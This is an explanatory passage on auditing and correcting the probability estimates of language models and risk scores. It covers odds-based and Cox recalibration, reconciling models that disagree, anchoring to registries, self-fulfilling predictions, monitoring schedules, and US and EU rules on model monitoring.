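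Dawid examined two ways of interpreting an individual's risk. The first takes a person's risk to be the rate among similar people, which leaves open which people count as similar. The second assigns each individual a probability and requires these probabilities to match the observed rate in every subset of cases that a computable rule could select using the available information. Dawid proved that any two sets of forecasts that meet this standard must eventually agree.

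The second approach doesn't settle which probability is right for one patient, although Chang and colleagues conclude that it solves the reference class problem. Their proof is about an endless series of cases, and two forecasters who meet the standard can still disagree about any finite number of them. The right probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Höltgen gives the example of Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, who built a device in the 1960s that helped them predict where a roulette ball would land. The right probabilities for them differed from those for everyone else watching the same wheel.

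With a finite number of cases, disagreement is at least a sign that someone can do better. Suppose two models have the same Brier score. If a forecaster simply averages their probabilities, x and y, the new score is lower by the average of

((x − y) / 2)²

If two equally accurate models always differ by 10 points, averaging their probabilities improves the Brier score by 0.0025. So two equally accurate models that often disagree cannot both be the best available.

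### Reconciling two models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* turns disagreements between two models into a procedure for correcting them, called Reconcile:

1. Choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement, such as 5 points, and what share of people the models may still disagree about at the end, such as 1%.
2. Find everyone on whom the models disagree. Put those to whom model A gives the higher probability in one group, and those to whom model B does in another.
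3. In each group, compare each model's average probability with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. For each model and group, multiply the square of this gap by the group's share of all the cases. Take the model and group with the highest result, and shift that model's probabilities for the group by the gap.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the models disagree about fewer than 1% of people.

Suppose two models assess 10,000 loan applicants and disagree about 1,200 of them:

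| Group | Model A | Model B | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 applicants | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| 500 applicants | 6% | 14% | 8% |

Model A in the first group has the highest result, 0.07 × 0.07², so its probability there falls from 18% to 11%, which is now within 5 points of B's. The next correction lowers B's probability in the second group from 14% to 8%, and the procedure stops.

At least one model must be wrong in any such group, because if the two models' average predictions differ by more than 5 points, the true rate can't be within 2.5 points of both. As with multicalibration, each correction reduces the corrected model's squared error, so the process must eventually end.

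The corrections need outcomes that neither model's developers used in training, and may need a great many of them. The paper proves that a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²) is enough to guarantee that the models disagree about no more than a share 2α of people, where ε is the difference that counts as a disagreement. If ε is 10 points and α is 5%, the formula gives 800,000 cases, before some further factors are included. The paper calls this "a remarkably small amount of data" because the number doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. It is still a lot for most hospitals and lenders, though two models with only a few large disagreements should need far fewer cases than this worst-case figure.

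Models can also agree and still be wrong. In the example, A still gives the second group a 6% chance of default, although 8% of them defaulted. Two models that share a blind spot would agree from the start, so the procedure would change nothing. Rainfall data can't distinguish a world in which each day has a 50% chance of rain from one in which the wet days were fixed at random long ago.

### What to do with one surprising number

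An auditor or user with only one surprising number can't run any of these tests, but can still check whether the evidence supports that number. Suppose an employee's lawyer has records of 400 discrimination claims similar to her client's, and 40 of them ended in judgment for the employee, a base rate of 10%. A model gives her client's claim a 60% chance of succeeding.

1. Ask for the evidence. The model cites an email in which a manager admits the reason for the dismissal. The lawyer should check that the email exists and says this. A model's explanation may not describe what actually produced its answer, so it also helps to remove the email from the description and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer stays near 60%, something else is responsible.
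2. Calculate the implied ratio. Moving from 10% to 60% takes a ratio of 13.5. In the lawyer's records, 12 of the 40 successful claims included a written admission, compared with 18 of the other 360. That is 30% against 5%, a ratio of 6, which supports a probability of 40%.
3. Check for double counting. The model also cites "evidence of discriminatory intent", but this turns out to be the same email. It adds nothing.
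4. Accept, discount or refer. If the model had said 40%, the lawyer could accept it. Since it said 60%, the lawyer should discount it to about 40%, and remember that this figure rests on only 30 past claims with an admission.

Often nobody has measured how common the cited fact is in each group. If the fact is minor, the user should stay close to the base rate. If it could override the base rate (a "broken leg"), such as a court ruling last week that changed the law, the case should go to someone who can judge it. The same applies to any case where the evidence is inconclusive and the answer would change a serious decision.

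The same check can also show when a probability is too close to the base rate. If a patient has just chosen to stop life-saving treatment and the model still gives the usual death rate, the implied ratio is 1, which means the estimate doesn't account for a decisive fact.

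## What should follow a failed check, and how long does a passed one hold?

When a model overstates risk, an auditor can often correct its probabilities without changing the model. This is called *recalibration*, which means adjusting the stated probabilities with a fitted rule so that they match observed rates. Which rule to use depends on whether the auditor has only a published rate or also knows the outcomes of individual cases.

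### With only a published rate

In the example of 2,000 loans, the model gave half the borrowers 2% and half 10%, an average of 6%, and 4% defaulted. Suppose the lender knows the 4% rate but not which borrowers defaulted. It can multiply the odds of every stated probability by the same factor:

factor = (0.04 / 0.96) / (0.06 / 0.94) = 0.65

A stated probability of 10% is odds of 0.111, and multiplying by 0.65 gives odds of 0.073, or a probability of 6.8%. In the same way, 2% becomes 1.3%. The new average is 4.04%, and a slightly smaller factor would make it exactly 4%. The actual default rates in the two halves were 6.5% and 1.5%, so the adjustment brings the probabilities close to both without using any individual borrower's outcome. The adjustment also lowers the Brier score from 0.0384, the same as the constant forecast's, to 0.0378.

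Adjusting the odds is safer than scaling the probabilities. If the published rate were twice the model's average, doubling a stated 60% would give 120%, but doubling its odds would give 75%.

Shifting every answer's odds by the same factor is valid if the model weighs the evidence in each case correctly and is wrong only about the base rate it starts from. This is because Bayes' rule multiplies the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio, so replacing a wrong base rate changes every answer's odds by the same factor. A published overall rate isn't enough to test this assumption. Suppose the model's answer of 2% was right for half the cases, and the true rate for the other half was 6%. The overall rate would still be 4%, but the shift would lower the correct 2% to 1.3%.

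The published rate also has to describe the right population. Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *LAVA*, had GPT-5 name the likely causes of deaths from interviews with relatives, a method meant for places where doctors certify few deaths. Doctors had certified the causes of these deaths, so the researchers could check the model's answers. They then reweighted the answers so that each cause's share came close to its share at five study sites, and tested the result at a sixth. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average accuracy of the estimated shares for adults rose from 0.73 to 0.77. In Mexico City it rose from 0.71 to 0.83. On the Tanzanian island of Pemba it fell from 0.58 to 0.53, probably because people there died of a different mix of causes from people at the other five sites.

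### How cancer researchers anchor individual risks to a registry

Epidemiologists have long built risk formulas whose individual predictions together match a registry's rate. The best known is the breast cancer model that Mitchell Gail and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute published in 1989. It uses a few facts about a woman, such as her age at her first period and how many close relatives have had the disease. Gail's team used one dataset to estimate how much each fact multiplies the risk. Later versions take the overall level of risk from US cancer registries.

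The two parts fit together through a baseline rate:

baseline rate = registry rate / average relative risk

Suppose a registry records 300 new cases a year per 100,000 women of a certain age. One in five of these women has a risk factor that doubles her risk, so the average relative risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The baseline rate, for women without the risk factor, is 300/1.2 = 250 per 100,000, and the rate for women with it is 500. The average across both groups is 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 500 = 300, which matches the registry. For a risk over several years, the model adds up the yearly risks, allowing for the chance that the woman dies of something else first. Successors such as Tyrer–Cuzick and BOADICEA add genetic information and a fuller family history, but still tie the total to population incidence.

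An auditor could use a language model in place of the risk factors. Suppose the model gives a woman a 6% chance of a disease, and its answers for a representative sample of women her age average 4%. Dividing 6% by 4% gives her a relative risk of 1.5. If the registry rate for her age is 2%, multiplying it by 1.5 gives an anchored risk of 3%. For common outcomes, the auditor should use odds instead. When incidence changes, the auditor only has to replace the registry rate.

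The relative risk is the weak point because the language model, unlike Gail's team, didn't estimate it from patient data. Even good anchoring to the base rate doesn't improve the ranking of individuals by risk. When Rockhill and colleagues tested the Gail model on US nurses in 2001, it predicted 94% as many cancers as occurred, but its AUC was only 0.58.

### With outcomes

An auditor who knows the outcomes can correct the spread of the probabilities as well as their level. The standard method, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958, is

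logit(new probability) = α + β · logit(stated probability)

where α and β are the intercept and slope from the earlier calibration test. For the loans they are −0.70 and 0.90, and the formula returns 1.5% and 6.5%. It fits perfectly because two parameters can always match two points. But 80 defaults were too few to show that the spread was wrong, and a lender with so little data should fix β at 1 and fit only the shift.

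Two other methods can follow more complicated errors:

- *Isotonic recalibration* replaces each stated probability with an observed rate, subject to the rule that a higher stated probability never gets a lower new one. If equal groups given 10%, 20% and 30% had rates of 8%, 15% and 12%, it would merge the last two at 13.5%.
- *Beta recalibration* uses three parameters, logit(new) = c + a · ln(s) − b · ln(1 − s), where s is the stated probability. It can bend low and high probabilities by different amounts. If a equals b, it is the same as Cox's method.

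*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compared such methods when data are scarce. The researchers gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, between 10 and 50 example patients and asked them to classify 400 others. The tasks were predicting death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to lymph nodes, and the type of leukaemia. The researchers used the token probabilities of the models' answers, and nearly all of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

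Recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores. But the methods differed in *net benefit*, which measures how useful the probabilities are for deciding whom to treat:

net benefit = (correctly treated − wrongly treated × R / (1 − R)) / all patients

R is the risk at which doctors would start treatment. Isotonic and beta recalibration did clearly better than Platt recalibration, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. For stomach cancer and leukaemia, Platt did worse than no recalibration because it squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range. If every patient's probability ends up between 15% and 25% and R is 10%, doctors will treat everyone, and the model's ranking will have no effect on who gets treated.

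Bigan and Dufour preferred beta recalibration overall. But they averaged results over nine sets of example patients, and the results varied a lot from set to set. A hospital with 20 patients has only one set, so its correction could be much worse than the average.

A probability's accuracy matters most near the threshold for acting on it. US guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke was above 7.5%, which implies that the benefit of treating someone who needs a statin is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if a score ranks people correctly, the recalibrated version with the highest net benefit is one that is accurate at the treatment threshold. It proposes giving extra weight to people near the threshold when fitting the correction,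 which makes the correction less precise because it relies on less data.

The auditor should check the corrected probabilities on new cases, whatever the correction method. If the error differs between groups, a single correction for everybody won't remove it, so the auditor needs a group-by-group method such as multicalibration.

### A base rate applied nine times

A base rate can also make good probabilities worse. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of which ended in a finding that a state had violated someone's rights. Each model gave a probability of a violation for the whole case and a score for each paragraph. Saka, who works at a legal-AI company, then combined the paragraph scores using Bayes' rule and related formulas, starting from the 89.8% rate of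 violations in a larger set of cases:

odds of violation = base-rate odds × product of (paragraph's odds / base-rate odds)

The average gap between stated probabilities and observed rates rose from 15.8 to 45.7 percentage points for Opus and from 20.5 to 46.3 for GPT-5.5.

The problem is visible in one case, where a court had refused to hear a father's paternity claim because it was late and the European Court found a violation. Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 56% and 97%, averaging 79%, but the formula turned these scores into a 12% chance of a violation. The base rate is 89.8%, or odds of 8.8, so the formula counted a paragraph scored at 70%, or odds of 2.3, as evidence against a violation. That would make sense if the model had started each paragraph from the base rate, but it probably treated a score near 50% as neutral.

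In this case, the base rate pushed the probabilities towards the less common outcome, not the more common one as Saka writes, because the formula multiplies by the base-rate odds once and divides by them nine times. Starting from 50% would not have fixed the method. The nine scores would have combined to more than 99.99%, because the formula treats overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence.

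Saka reports that recalibration with a single parameter removed nearly all of the gap. This evidence is weak because the correction in the published curves was fitted to the same cases used to test it. Averaging the paragraph scores, with no base rate or correction, had kept the gap to 16.0 points for Opus and 12.5 for GPT-5.5. Recalibration also can't recover lost information. In a version that used word counts instead of a language model, the formula gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000, and no recalibration rule can separate cases that have the same number.

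The base rate should be applied once, at the end. If a 70% probability were calibrated for the balanced sample, multiplying its odds by 8.8 would give 95% for a caseload in which 89.8% of cases end in a violation.

Another response to a failed check is to use the model only where it is reliable. Saka tuned the word-count system to decide a case only when it was confident. It decided 14% of 1,000 cases and was right about 96.8% of those, compared with 89.8% for always answering "violation". But for the rarer "no violation" decisions, the system exceeded its permitted error rate in 46% of trials.

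### Replacing the number instead of repairing it

If a tested formula already answers the question, the language model can read the records and pass the facts to the formula, so it doesn't need to state a probability itself. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tried this with the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a stroke risk score, a bleeding risk score and EuroSCORE II, which estimates the chance of dying from heart surgery. Heart specialists worked out the correct scores.

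The results below are averages over the three scores. Agreement is 1 if the scores always fall in the same risk category as the specialists' and 0 if they match only as often as chance would produce:

| Who worked out the score | Agreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Language model with retrieved papers, then fixed code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Treating doctors, in their notes | 0.31 | 1.34 |
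| Language model with expert instructions, then fixed code | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The typical error mixes points on two short scales with percentage points of surgical risk, so it mostly reflects EuroSCORE II. The models working alone read about 92% of that score's facts correctly, but most couldn't calculate the score from them. For five of the six, the final figure matched the one implied by the model's own list of facts in at most 16% of cases. The models also applied wrong definitions; several, for example, counted any history of high blood pressure as a bleeding risk, when the bleeding score counts only a systolic pressure above 160.

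Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, connected GPT-4 to QRisk3, a British calculator of heart disease and stroke risk, and to the documents behind it. The combined system answered 126 of 127 questions correctly, compared with 56 for GPT-4 alone. Much of that gap was inevitable because 30 of the questions required running the calculator.

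Neither study compared the scores with what happened to patients. A correctly computed score can still be miscalibrated, as the original EuroSCORE became. A formula also ignores facts that aren't among its inputs, such as a patient's decision to stop treatment. Replacing the model's number with a formula's is the better choice when the formula has recently been checked against outcomes in a similar population and passed. Otherwise, repairing the model's own number may be the only option.

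### Why a pass expires

A passed check applies to one version of a model, one group of users and one period. Providers can update or withdraw a commercial model at any time. Bigan and Dufour point out that a hospital can avoid these changes by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But an unchanged model's knowledge goes out of date. The version of GPT-4 that Imrie and colleagues tested had learned from text up to April 2023, and England's guidelines replaced the QRISK2 calculator with QRISK3 the next month.

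A model that passed a check can become inaccurate when its mix of users changes, even if the model and the risk within each group stay the same. The earlier model that gave everyone a 10% risk was right on average only because it had equal numbers of women, whose rate was 12%, and men, whose rate was 8%. If women became 80% of its users, the overall rate would rise to 11.2% and the model's estimate would be too low.

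Base rates change too. If a recession doubles the default rate from 4% to 8%, a lender can multiply the odds again, this time by 2.1. This adjustment will be only partly right if the recession also changes which borrowers default, for example by hitting builders harder than pharmacies.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can make itself come true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unconscious patients a 90% chance of dying, although only 60% would die if treatment continued. Doctors who see this prediction stop treating 75 of the patients, all of whom die. Of the 25 who are still treated, 15 die. With 90 deaths in total, the model passes with an O/E ratio of exactly 1, even though about 30 of the 75 would have lived if their treatment had continued.

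Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 200 hospital patients a 30% chance of a fall. Nurses take precautions that halve the risk, and 30 patients fall instead of 60. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is 0.5, so the model seems to overstate the risk twofold. If the hospital then recalibrates the 30% to 15%, and nurses take precautions only above 20%, the next 200 such patients will get no precautions and about 60 will fall.

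An auditor can estimate the real risk from cases where nobody acted on the prediction. Of the 25 unconscious patients who stayed on treatment, 60% died, which exposes the error. This works only if those 25 were otherwise similar to the rest. Doctors are more likely to continue treating the patients who look strongest, and those patients' death rate would understate the risk for the whole group. Records from before the hospital adopted the model avoid this bias, but they may reflect older treatments.

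Randomising which patients' numbers the nurses see is more reliable. The hospital could calculate the risk for 400 patients and show it to the nurses for a random half. If 60 of the 200 patients with hidden numbers fall, the 30% was right. If only 30 of the others fall, showing the number prevented about 30 falls, with a margin of error of about 16 either way. The fall rate in the hidden half measures the risk under the hospital's usual care, which includes any precautions nurses take on their own judgment.

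A hospital can't ethically hide a warning it knows is helpful. But if it is introducing the model gradually anyway, it can choose at random which wards get it first.

### A monitoring schedule

Here is a possible schedule for the lender. The thresholds are examples, and the lender should choose its own before monitoring starts:

| When | What to check | What triggers a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | The model's answers to the same 200 test cases | The average moves by more than 3 points |
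| Every month | The mix of applicants and the average stated probability | A group's share moves by 10 points, or the average by a quarter |
| Every quarter | The O/E ratio for the latest four quarters of known outcomes | The ratio is outside 0.8–1.25 and its interval excludes 1 |
| When new default statistics appear | The base rate and its definition | The rate moves by a fifth, or the definition changes |
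| Immediately | Changes to the model, prompt, tools, law or lending policy | Any change that could affect the answers |

The weekly test doesn't depend on outcomes, so it can catch an unannounced update within days. If single answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages over 200 cases has a standard error of 1 point (10 × √(2/200)). A move of 3 points is therefore very unlikely to be noise. If the answers vary less, as they may for rare outcomes, the threshold should be lower.

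The quarterly check pools a year of outcomes because one quarter has too few. With 20 defaults, the interval for the O/E ratio extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Over three years, a perfectly calibrated model would have a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent quarterly tests at the 5% level. The pooled years overlap, so the exact figure differs, but the lender still needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated testing, such as the betting test of Zhou and colleagues.

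A lender has to wait until January 2027 to learn whether a loan made in January 2026 defaults within a year, and by then it may be using a different model. The lender should therefore keep the original case descriptions and test the new model on them, provided that the new model's training data could not have included the outcomes.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main rules on monitoring leave gaps for language models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it as products, clients and markets change. Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" if a model persistently misses the bank's own thresholds. The same principles apply to models a bank buys from vendors.

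But the guidance is not enforceable, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. A bank that asks a chatbot for default probabilities must therefore set its own controls. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models.

EU law is stricter for banks that use their own default estimates to set their capital. The Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to compare those estimates regularly with the actual default rates in each risk grade, and to analyse any rate outside the expected range. The Solvency II directive similarly requires insurers that calculate their capital with their own models to test the results regularly against experience. Neither rule covers every probability a bank or insurer might get from an AI model.

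The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter IX* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from their use, so that they can correct problems quickly. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty for such products as in force since August 2026, but the duty probably binds no one until the definition applies.

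Providers will need a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor every device they sell, including software. The regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot usually falls outside it, even if many people ask it about their chances of having diabetes.
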